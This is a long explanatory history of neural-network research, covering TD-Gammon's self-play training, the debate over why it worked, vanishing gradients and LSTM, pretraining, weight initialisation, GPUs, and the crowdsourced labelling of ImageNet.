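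Computing power was just as scarce. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on one processor. A 256-by-256-pixel photograph has 64 times as many positions to scan as LeNet-5's input, so training on the same number of photographs would have taken about four to six months, even with no more feature maps. Researchers who wanted to recognise objects in photographs mostly continued to design features by hand and trained only the final classifier.

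## Learning backgammon through self-play

Positions in a board game are harder to label than pictures of digits, because even experts misjudge them. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained networks on the results of games they played against themselves. His program TD-Gammon came close to the level of the world's best backgammon players.

In backgammon, two players roll dice and move 15 checkers each along a track of 24 points, in opposite directions. The first to move every checker off the end wins. A player who lands on a single enemy checker, called a blot, sends it back to the start of its route. Two or more checkers on a point keep the opponent from landing there. The stake doubles if the loser has not taken off any checkers (a gammon), and either player can offer to double it during the game.

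Chess programs of the time relied on looking many moves ahead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains why this works badly in backgammon. Two dice give 21 different rolls, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so every turn has several hundred possible continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well without searching far.

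### Neurogammon and expert examples

Tesauro first tried supervised learning. *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* describes how he and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks on a large set of positions that a human expert had scored. His next program, Neurogammon, learned from records of 400 games in which Tesauro had played both sides. Backpropagation trained it to rank the move he had chosen above the alternatives.

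Neurogammon's inputs included the position of the checkers and hand-made numerical features that expert players care about, such as the strength of a blockade or the chance that a blot will be hit. Tesauro (1989) reports in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that Neurogammon won all five of its matches in London and became the first learning program to win a tournament. It played only at a strong intermediate level by human standards, and a program that imitates an expert also learns the expert's mistakes.

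### How temporal-difference learning works

A value function estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Temporal-difference learning trains it by moving the value of each position towards the value of the next, rather than waiting for the end of the game and moving every value towards the result. Only the last position's value moves directly towards the actual result, but over many games, information about the result spreads back to earlier positions.

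Suppose a bad move leads to a position that wins only 20% of the time, and the network already estimates this correctly. The player then wins with a lucky roll. Training on the result would raise the value of the bad move towards 100%, whereas temporal-difference learning moves it towards 20%. The drawback of temporal-difference learning is that the network's estimate for the next position may be wrong, especially early in training.

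Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the idea in 1959. Richard Sutton developed it into a general method in 1988 and argued that it learns faster and predicts better than training on final outcomes. His algorithm TD(λ) includes both approaches as special cases. If Y(t) is the network's output for the position at time t, then after each move:

change in a weight = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × [s(t) + λ × s(t−1) + λ² × s(t−2) + …]

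Here α is the learning rate, and s(t) is the slope of the output at time t with respect to that weight, which backpropagation computes. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a surprise at time t changes the values of earlier positions. At the end of the game, the result replaces Y(t+1). The program can keep the last bracket as a running total, multiplying it by λ and adding the new slope at each step, so it doesn't have to store the whole game.

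The simplest case is a table with a separate value for every position, so that each slope is 1 for its own position and 0 for the others. Suppose a game passes through positions A, B and C, with values of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, and ends in a win, which counts as 1. The three differences are +0.10, −0.20 and +0.60. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new values depend on λ:

| Position | Old value | New value, λ = 0 | New value, λ = 0.7 | New value, λ = 1 |
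|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.622 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With λ = 0, A's value moves a tenth of the way towards B's old value, B's value a tenth of the way towards C's old value, and C's value a tenth of the way towards the value of the win. With λ = 1, all three values move a tenth of the way towards the value of the win. With λ = 0.7, A's value changes by +0.010 after the first move, −0.014 after the second (0.1 × 0.7 × −0.20) and +0.029 at the end (0.1 × 0.49 × 0.60).

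Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to store a value for each in a table. A neural network uses the same weights to evaluate every position, so adjusting them for one position also changes the values of similar ones.

### How TD-Gammon encoded the board and trained

TD-Gammon represented the raw board with 198 inputs. Each point had four inputs for each player. The first was 1 if the player had at least one checker there, the second if at least two, and the third if at least three. The fourth was half the number of checkers beyond three. The other six inputs showed the checkers that had been hit or taken off, and whose turn it was.

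This encoding contains no strategy, but it suits backgammon, where a single checker is a weakness and a pair is a strength. A network can represent this with a negative weight on the first input and a larger positive weight on the second.

The inputs fed into one hidden layer, which had up to 40 units in the early experiments and 80 in the first full version of TD-Gammon. In the simplest design, a single output estimated White's chance of winning. TD-Gammon had four outputs, for a normal win or a gammon by either side.

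To choose a move, the program tried every legal move and ran the network on each resulting position. It then played the move with the best expected result for the side whose turn it was. The same network played both sides and adjusted its weights after every move. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro used a learning rate of 0.1 and a λ of 0.7.

He had reasons to expect failure. As the network's values changed, its moves changed too, which changed the correct values it was trying to learn. Theory guaranteed success only when the network had no hidden units and the way of playing stayed fixed. The starting weights were random, so the first games were senseless and lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in a normal game.

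Even so, within a few thousand games the networks learned to hit blots, avoid leaving their own, and make new points. A weighted sum of the inputs can express these habits, and it already plays better than a typical human beginner. Later the networks learned to value checkers according to where the others were. For example, holding the seventh point from the end is useful while other checkers still have to come home, but a liability once they have all passed it.

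### What came from the raw board and what from added features

Tesauro measured strength with Gammontool, a commercial program by Sun Microsystems. Human beginners beat it about 40% of the time, intermediate players 60% and experts 75%. Before training, his networks won about 1% of their games. His experiments allow a comparison of two ways of training, with and without hand-made features:

| Training | Raw board only | With hand-made features |
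|---|---|---|
| Expert choices | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

Both networks in the raw-board column had the same inputs, and the expert-trained one had learned from more than 15,000 positions. The self-play network won 55% of the 10,000 games they played against each other. Tesauro suggested that the expert-trained network did worse because it had copied the experts' preference for slow blocking games, which often produce complicated positions that it could not evaluate. A network that learns from its own games practices the positions that its own style of play produces.

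The raw-board network also tied with Neurogammon, winning 50% of another 10,000 games, although Neurogammon had the hand-made features. The raw-board network had evidently learned useful features by itself. One of its hidden units roughly measured who was ahead in the race, and another measured the prospects of an attack by Black.

Adding Neurogammon's features to self-play produced a network that won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon. The new network also had 80 hidden units instead of 40 and had played more than 300,000 training games instead of 200,000. Both changes usually helped, so the features account for only part of the gain. Training took over a month on an IBM workstation.

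Tesauro's networks played rather poorly once the two sides had passed each other and only a race remained. The Gammontool scores don't reflect this weakness, because in those tests Gammontool made the moves for both sides during the race.

### TD-Gammon's versions and their results against experts

TD-Gammon used the hand-made features from version 1.0 onwards. Version 1.0 searched one ply, looking only at the positions it could reach with its own move. Version 2.0 used a two-ply search, which also considered the opponent's 21 possible rolls and the best reply to each.

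| Version | Training games | Search | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | 1 ply | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | lost by 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | 2 ply | Kent Goulding, Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester and others | lost by 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | 2 ply | Bill Robertie | lost by 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 (1995) | 1.5 million | 3 ply | Neil Kazaross | won a 25-point match |
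| 3.1 (1998) | over 6 million | 3 ply | Malcolm Davis | lost by 8 points in 100 games |

Robertie and Magriel were former world champions, and Davis was ranked eleventh in the world in 1991. The trend is impressive, but the samples are small. A gammon after one double is worth four points, so a single game could have turned the one-point loss to Robertie into a win. In 1998, TD-Gammon lost 32 points in one game after a mistaken double, but it was 24 points ahead over the other 99 games. It had never learned when to double, because Tesauro left doubling out of the training and added a formula for it afterwards.

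Expert opinion was more favourable than the scores. Robertie judged that version 2.1 played within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and thought it would be the favourite in a long session because it never got tired. Woolsey, one of the top players of the time, analysed dozens of its games and said that "its positional judgment is far better than mine", but he found humans better in some technical positions that reward exact calculation.

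Woolsey based much of his analysis on rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. This removes most of the luck that makes short matches uninformative. In a rollout analysis of the 1998 match, TD-Gammon lost an estimated 0.05 points per game through errors in moving checkers, and Davis lost 0.18. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) concludes that with a shallow search TD-Gammon "surpasses even the best human players". The rollouts support this for moving checkers, but the match scores alone show only that the program played about as well as those players.

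TD-Gammon chose moves well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and a good move is often only a hundredth of a point better than a slightly worse one. The errors mostly cancelled when it compared moves, because the positions a player can reach from one roll are similar and the network tended to overrate or underrate them all by a similar amount. For example, if two moves are worth 0.30 and 0.28 points and the network rates them at 0.41 and 0.39, it still picks the better one.

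### Changes in human opening play

For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, called slotting, leaves a blot (a lone checker) where the opponent can easily hit it. If the opponent misses, the player can cover the blot on the next turn and hold a strong blocking point.

In 1992 Robertie published rollouts by TD-Gammon which showed that using the 1 to split the two rearmost checkers, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point, was better. Since TD-Gammon already preferred this play, its rollouts were not independent evidence. But a few top players tried the split and did well with it in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. Slotting later made a modest comeback for rolls of 2-1.

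TD-Gammon's choices also differed from those of experts in less familiar positions. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved of. In TD-Gammon's rollouts, a different play scored better by nearly a tenth of a point. That play moved two checkers from a defensive point that experts valued to one they had underrated.

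### Pollack and Blair's simpler method

Other programmers soon repeated Tesauro's success, including Boyan (1992) in a master's thesis at Cambridge. But repeating the same method does not show which part of it matters. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) suspected that the success was due mostly to the game itself, and tested this by removing temporal differences and backpropagation.

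Their network had 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. The program made a challenger by adding small random numbers to the champion's weights. The two then played two pairs of games. To reduce the effect of luck, both games in a pair used the same dice rolls, with the order of play reversed. If the challenger won at least three of the four games, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Later in training, a challenger had to win five games out of six, and then seven out of eight.

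After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best player Pollack and Blair produced won about 45%, which they believed matched Tesauro's raw-board networks. They concluded that temporal-difference learning had given "some advantage" but "was not essential" to TD-Gammon's success.

Their explanation was that the outcome of a backgammon game stays uncertain for a long time. In games between copies of their trained network, each side's chance of winning usually remained between 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other. Almost every move could therefore affect the result, so the network could learn from it. In Monopoly, which also uses dice, an early lead in property tends to keep growing, so there is little left to learn after a bad start.

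They also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. The network improved quickly against a weak opponent, then slowed once it was winning most games. It learned very slowly at first against a strong opponent because it lost so often. Self-play worked better than either because the opponent improved along with the learner, which kept the chance of winning near 50%.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, replied by testing his old networks against Pubeval under the same conditions:

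| Network | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, 20 hidden units | 40–45% |
| Temporal differences, 10 hidden units | 50.7% |
| Temporal differences, 20 hidden units | 55.7% |
| Temporal differences, 40 hidden units | 60.2% |

By his estimate, the gap between the two networks with 20 hidden units was about as large as that between an average human player and a world-class one. The test put his network at a slight disadvantage, because it had learned to play for gammons and the test counted only wins.

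Tesauro then repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached 41%. The weights were still very small when the network stopped improving. Small weights keep every hidden unit in the middle of its S-shaped curve, where the curve is almost straight, so the network can compute little more than a single weighted sum. Pubeval consists of two weighted sums, one for races and one for all other positions. Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only the simple part of the game that a weighted sum can capture and had missed everything that depends on context.

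Tesauro's reply settles the question of playing strength. His explanation for the gap is plausible but less certain, since he did not show why hill-climbing stopped improving where it did. Other evolutionary methods can do better. *GP-Gammon* (2005) evolved backgammon programs instead of adjusting a network's weights, and its best program won 58% of its games against Pubeval. Pollack and Blair were probably right that backgammon is unusually forgiving, since even random changes to 3,980 weights produced a decent player. But this does not explain how TD-Gammon progressed from decent play to master level.

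### Why the method did not soon work for chess and Go

Tesauro agreed that the dice helped. They force a self-playing program into a wide variety of positions. Without them, it may keep playing a narrow range of games and settle on a poor strategy that works only against itself, as researchers had already seen in checkers and Go. Pollack and Blair added that two copies of a chess program could stop improving by steering every game towards a draw, an outcome backgammon does not allow.

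Dice also help games end. Even two random players eventually finish a game of backgammon, partly because checkers move backwards only when an opponent hits them. In a game without dice, two untrained networks might repeat the same moves forever and never receive a result to learn from.

The dice probably make the value function smoother as well. Moving one checker usually changes the chance of winning only a little, whereas in chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one. But the dice also add noise to the training signal, because a lucky roll alone can make the next position look good.

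Choosing some moves at random helped programs learn games without dice, but the lack of dice was not the only obstacle. A self-taught Othello program trained this way beat a conventional program of "intermediate-advanced" strength. Early experiments with chess and Go were encouraging but produced programs far weaker than the best human players.

Tesauro pointed to a further difficulty with chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends so much on the pieces around it that a weighted sum of the raw inputs might play worse than a beginner. In backgammon, such a sum already gives sensible play, which a network can then improve on. Fully connected networks are also poorly suited to local patterns of Go stones, just as they are to the strokes of a digit. In chess, self-taught networks had to compete with programs that could already search many moves ahead. No program that learned Go entirely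 from self-play surpassed the best human players until AlphaGo Zero did in 2017.

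## Making deeper networks trainable, 1991 to 2011

TD-Gammon had one hidden layer, and the fully connected digit networks of the 1990s had one or two. Extra layers should help, because each one can build more complicated features from those in the layer before, and backpropagation can pass error signals through any number of layers. But Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that by the late 1980s researchers had found that networks with many layers were hard to train in practice. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, explained the main reason in 1991, and other researchers spent much of the next twenty years looking for ways around it.

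### Vanishing and exploding error signals

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at every layer by a weight and by the slope of a unit's activation function. For the logistic function, that slope is at most 0.25. In a chain of ten hidden units, one per layer, with every weight equal to 1, at most about one millionth (0.25¹⁰) of the signal remains. The weights near the input then barely change, so the later layers receive features that are still almost random.

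The signal can also grow. If the slope times the weight is the same at every layer, the result depends on how close that product is to 1:

| Slope × weight | Signal left after 10 layers | Signal left after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00000095 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.000027 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 13,781 |

A vanishing signal makes learning extremely slow. An exploding one makes the weights jump back and forth without settling.

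In his German diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) studied this problem in recurrent networks. A recurrent network feeds its units' outputs back into the network at the next time step, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Minsky and Papert had shown that such a network is equivalent to an ordinary layered network with a copy of every unit for each time step. Training a recurrent network to use an input from 100 steps earlier is therefore as hard as training a network with 100 layers.

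In Hochreiter's experiments, the units' outputs mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an average slope of 0.22, and the starting weights had an average size of 0.1. Each layer therefore reduced the signal along any one route to about 0.022 of its previous size. Wider layers add routes, but about half of them carry a positive signal and half a negative one, so most of the total cancels out. By his formula, having 16 units per layer raises this fraction only about fourfold (the square root of 16), so each layer still reduces the signal to about 0.088 of its previous size.

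Hochreiter and Schmidhuber pointed out in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) that larger weights do not solve the problem. A large weight also pushes the unit towards the flat ends of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. For a logistic unit with an input of 1 and no bias, the slope times the weight is 0.20 for a weight of 1, 0.21 for a weight of 2, 0.07 for a weight of 4 and 0.003 for a weight of 8. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it speeds up the late layers as much as the early ones.

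Schmidhuber, who supervised the thesis, calls it a milestone. He is not a neutral judge, but its analysis is sound, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a very similar one in 1994.

### Long short-term memory

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was a unit whose slope times its weight is exactly 1. The unit's output equals its total, so its slope is 1, and it connects to itself with a fixed weight of 1. It therefore keeps its value from one time step to the next, and an error signal travelling back through it keeps its size.

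This unit works badly on its own. The same incoming weight would have to admit the one input worth remembering and block all the later ones, so training would push it in opposite directions. The outgoing weight has the same problem, because it has to pass on the stored value at the right moment and keep it from disturbing the rest of the network at other times.

Long short-term memory (LSTM) solves this with two extra units called gates, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The unit and its gates form a memory cell:

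stored value = previous stored value + input gate × new input

output of the cell = output gate × stored value

(The new input and the stored value also pass through S-shaped curves.) Suppose a network has to report, at the end of a long sequence, whether the first symbol was an X or a Y. At the first step the input gate opens, and the cell stores +1 for X or −1 for Y. The input gate then stays shut for a thousand steps while the network reads other symbols, and at the end the output gate opens. The gates learn when to open and shut. They have their own weights, and the error at the end of the sequence can travel back to the first step without shrinking and adjust them.

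Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that LSTM could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, whereas earlier recurrent networks, according to Schmidhuber, already failed at gaps of 10 steps. The online introduction *Long Short-Term Memory* compares methods on the embedded Reber grammar, a test where a network reading a string of letters must remember the second letter to predict the second-to-last. LSTM always learned to do this, usually after about 10,000 strings, while one older method sometimes learned it after about 100,000.

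These were artificial problems, and some tests of the time were easier than they looked. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that they could solve many of the published ones faster by guessing all the weights at random until a network worked than by training. Later experiments gave stronger evidence of what LSTM could learn. In one, it learned to recognise strings of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. After training on strings with at most 10 of each letter, it handled strings with up to 1,000 of each, so it had learned to count.

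LSTM keeps error signals alive across time steps. It did nothing for ordinary layered networks, such as those that classify a single image.

### Pretraining one layer at a time

In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train the early layers of a deep network without an error signal from the output. Their method trains one layer at a time on unlabelled examples and uses backpropagation only at the end.

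Each layer learns as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simplified version of the network Hinton had worked on in the 1980s. It has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but there are no connections within either group. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, describe the steps:

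1. Set the visible units to a training image. Each hidden unit switches on with a probability given by the logistic function of its total.
2. Use the same weights in the other direction to produce a reconstruction of the image from the hidden units, and then compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Change each weight by the learning rate times the difference between how often its two units are on together for real images and how often they are on together for reconstructions.

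For example, if a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for 60% of real images but only 40% of reconstructions, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight between them by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02. The weights stop changing on average once each pair is on together as often in the reconstructions as in the data. By then the hidden units represent regularities in the images, such as pen strokes. Their outputs become the data for the next layer, which learns in the same way. After the last layer has been trained, backpropagation adjusts all the weights using labelled examples.

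Backpropagation still sends only a weak signal to the early layers, but they now start with useful features and need only small corrections. On the MNIST digits, a pretrained network reached a test error of 1.2% without training on distorted images. This was better than the fully connected networks and the standard support vector machine of 1998, but worse than LeNet-5. According to Schmidhuber, the name "deep learning" dates from this time.

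Pretraining was an older idea. In 1987, Dana Ballard had stacked networks that each learned to reproduce their own input through a hidden layer. In 1991, Schmidhuber built a stack of recurrent networks in which each one learned to predict its next input and passed on only the inputs it had failed to predict, so the higher networks received much shorter sequences. This method works only if much of the input is predictable, a limitation that LSTM does not have.

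Researchers disagreed about why pretraining helped. One study found that pretraining starts backpropagation in a region of the error landscape where solutions work better on new examples. But Bengio and colleagues had shown in 2007 that training one layer at a time using labeled examples also beat ordinary backpropagation. This suggested that at least part of the trouble came from the random weights that ordinary training started with.

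### Better starting weights

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) studied what went wrong when deep networks were trained without pretraining. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each and recorded the units' outputs and error signals during training. One task used computer-drawn images of one or two shapes, each a triangle, parallelogram or ellipse. The network had to name the shapes present, regardless of their size, angle and position. The computer could draw as many images as needed, so overfitting was not a concern.

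With logistic units, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly fell to almost 0. Glorot and Bengio suggested that this happens because the early layers start with random weights and produce features that are useless for the task. The output layer does better at first by ignoring these features, so training pushes the last hidden layer's outputs towards 0. The logistic curve is nearly flat there, so almost no error signal gets through to improve the early layers. A network with four hidden layers slowly escaped from this state, but one with five never did.

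The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, avoids this problem. It is also S-shaped, but runs from −1 to 1, so an output of 0 is in the middle of the curve, where the slope is 1. With tanh units, the size of the starting weights becomes the main concern.

Glorot and Bengio measured the spread of signals by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When a unit adds up n independent weighted inputs, the variance of the total is n times the variance of the weights times the variance of the inputs. The usual rule was to pick starting weights at random between −1/√n and 1/√n. The variance of such weights is 1/(3n), so each layer cuts the signal's variance to a third. After ten layers, the signal's typical size has fallen to 1/243 of its original value.

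To keep signals the same size on the way forward, the variance of the weights should be 1/n, where n is the number of units in the layer before. To do the same for error signals on the way back, n should be the number of units in the layer after. Glorot and Bengio compromised by using the average of the two numbers, which means picking weights at random between these limits:

± √6 / √(units in the layer before + units in the layer after)

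For two layers of 1,000 units, the limits are ±0.055, whereas the old rule gives ±0.032. This small change had a large effect on the harder task. The table gives the test errors of networks with five hidden layers:

| Units | Starting weights | Shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | old rule | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% |
| Tanh | old rule | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
| Tanh | new rule | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% |

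If the nine possible answers to the shapes task were equally common, random guessing would be wrong about 89% of the time, so the logistic network had learned very little. The same kind of network had an error rate of only 2.21% on MNIST, so good results on MNIST are weak evidence that a method can train deep networks.

Glorot and Bengio also found that the vanishing-signal explanation was incomplete. With the old rule, error signals at the start of training were smaller in the early layers, as expected, but the slopes for the weights were about the same size in every layer. The slope for a weight is the error signal times the input on that connection, and the inputs were larger in the early layers, where the signal from the image had not yet shrunk. These larger inputs offset the smaller error signals, although deeper networks still had smaller slopes overall. Once training began, the slopes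 in different layers came to differ in size. The new rule removed much of the gap between ordinary and pretrained networks, but Glorot and Bengio wrote that many of their observations remained unexplained.

### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative ones. In the chain of ten units with weights of 1, the whole error signal gets through if every unit's total is positive, whereas logistic units would let through at most a millionth of it.

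Rectified linear units, unlike purely linear ones, benefit from extra layers because different inputs switch on different sets of units, and the network computes a different weighted sum for each set. A unit that is off passes back no error signal, but when each layer has many units, some are usually on and pass the signal back. The weights still multiply that signal, so their starting values matter.

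In 2011, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that deep networks of rectifier units could reach their best results without pretraining if they had a large set of labelled examples. Pretraining could still help when most of the examples were unlabelled.

### Training on graphics processors

All these methods needed a lot of computing. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed to draw images on screens, suited the work well because a layer of a network computes thousands of weighted sums that do not depend on one another, and a GPU can calculate many of them at once. Using GPUs this way was awkward at first because programmers had to express their calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 the manufacturer NVIDIA released CUDA, a general programming language for its chips.

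Raina and colleagues, at Stanford University, used an NVIDIA card with 240 processing cores. Moving data to and from the card was the main bottleneck. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic itself took only 0.5% of that time. They therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches. They timed restricted Boltzmann machines of four sizes on a million examples each:

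| Visible × hidden units | Dual-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

Training sped up more for larger networks because they gave the cores more to do at once. For a network with four layers and about 100 million weights, training time fell from several weeks to about a day. The pretrained networks that Raina and colleagues found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. Their own experiments measured only speed, not whether the larger networks recognised anything better.

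### Digit recognition without pretraining

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks needed pretraining or just more training time. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with ordinary backpropagation, without pretraining. A GPU made backpropagation about 40 times faster.

Before each pass through the training set, their program distorted all 60,000 images in a new way. It rotated or slanted them by up to 15 degrees, stretched or squeezed them, and added small wobbles like those of an unsteady hand. It turned 1s and 7s by at most 7.5 degrees, since the two are easy to confuse. The networks almost never trained on the same image twice, so they were unlikely to overfit even with millions of weights.

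| Units in the hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The best network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, and its second-ranked answer was correct for 30 of those 35. The previous record was 0.39%, set by a convolutional network with pretraining. Without the GPU, training the best network would have taken about half a year.

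Cireşan and colleagues concluded that performance "clearly profits" from more layers and more units. The table shows a benefit only from increasing both together, because the first four networks get wider as they get deeper, and the network with nine hidden layers did worse than the one with five.

The results show that pretraining was not necessary for MNIST, given enough computing time and a way to make more labelled examples. Schmidhuber, who took part in the work, adds that plain backpropagation reached 0.95% error when the only distortions were small shifts. Pretraining had reached 1.2% with no distortions at all, so pretraining had no clear advantage there either. But the method was slightly less plain than its description suggests. The units used a stretched tanh curve with a slope of 1.14 at its centre, and the starting weights lay between −0.05 and 0.05. For layers of 1,000 units,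 these choices nearly match Glorot and Bengio's rule and keep signals nearly the same size from layer to layer.

Pretraining therefore seems to have substituted for the suitable units and starting weights, fast hardware and large labelled datasets that researchers lacked in 2006. It remained useful where labels were scarce. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their experiment supports this for digits, since it used backpropagation, which was decades old, and distorted training images, which were not new either. It is weaker evidence for harder tasks, because in Glorot and Bengio's tests the choice of units and starting weights made little difference on MNIST but a large one on the shapes.

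A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), combined several such networks, each trained on digits with a different correction for width or slant. The combination outperformed all previously published methods on MNIST. The network that won the ImageNet photograph contest in 2012 used GPUs and rectified linear units, without pretraining.

### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

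Deep networks had their first large practical success in speech recognition. A speech recogniser must identify the sounds in a recording and the words they form. In older systems, a hidden Markov model described how speech sounds follow one another, and a second statistical model scored how well each short stretch of the recording matched each sound. Researchers replaced the second model with a deep network and usually kept the hidden Markov model.

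How a sound appears in a recording depends on the sounds around it, so it helps to consider a longer stretch of speech at once. Ravanelli (2017), in *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition*, describes the older systems as basically inadequate for this and considers deep networks' ability to do it one of the main reasons for their success.

The first of these networks relied on pretraining. In 2010, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton reported an error rate of 26.7% on TIMIT, a standard test of identifying phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. The phoneme error rate is a stricter measure than the word error rate, because a full recogniser can use information about words to correct many wrongly identified phonemes. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recall in *Deep learning* that the approach soon set records on tasks with large vocabularies too, and that by 2012 versions of the 2009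 network were running on Android phones.

LSTM networks also made progress in speech recognition, without pretraining. In 2003 they roughly matched older systems at recognising spoken digits, and in 2007 they outperformed them at spotting keywords in speech. In 2009 they won three contests in reading connected handwriting, in French, Arabic and Farsi, which Schmidhuber counts as the first official international pattern-recognition contests won by recurrent networks. By 2013 an LSTM network held the record on TIMIT.

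## Recognising objects in ImageNet photographs in 2012

By 2012 deep networks worked well for speech, but most computer-vision researchers still designed their features by hand. That year a convolutional network from the University of Toronto won the main contest for recognising objects in photographs, with a top-5 error of 16.4% against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network, later named AlexNet after its programmer Alex Krizhevsky, had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Training it required far more labelled photographs than anyone had in the 1990s. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had started at Princeton University.

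### How Li's group labelled millions of photographs

When Li arrived at Princeton in January 2007, her office was next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum's (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*). Fellbaum worked on WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". Li set out to find 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun groups.

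Well-known collections of the time had about 9,000 to 30,000 pictures. Li thought researchers paid too much attention to models and too little to data, but many colleagues disagreed. Lee reports in *How a stubborn computer scientist accidentally launched the deep learning boom* that a mentor told Li, "You've taken this idea way too far." Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, told Princeton Engineering that "prestige comes from building models".

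Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) collected the pictures for ImageNet by sending the words for each category to several search engines, which returned at most about a thousand results each. To get more, they added the name of the broader category, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the words into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one search result in ten matched the category.

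People therefore had to check the candidates. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recall that they first planned to use students. At two pictures a second, one person would have needed 19 years without a break to check 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories three times. They also considered letting programs do part of the sorting, but the resulting collection could have been no better than the programs. They instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries sorted pictures for ImageNet.

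Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the category and marked those that contained the object. Because workers made mistakes and often disagreed about specialised categories, the group had at least ten of them vote on a sample of pictures from each category. It used these votes to calculate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be for that category. Two "yes" votes with none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The system then collected votes on each remaining picture until they gave enough confidence in the result. When other people checked a sample of the finished categories, 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

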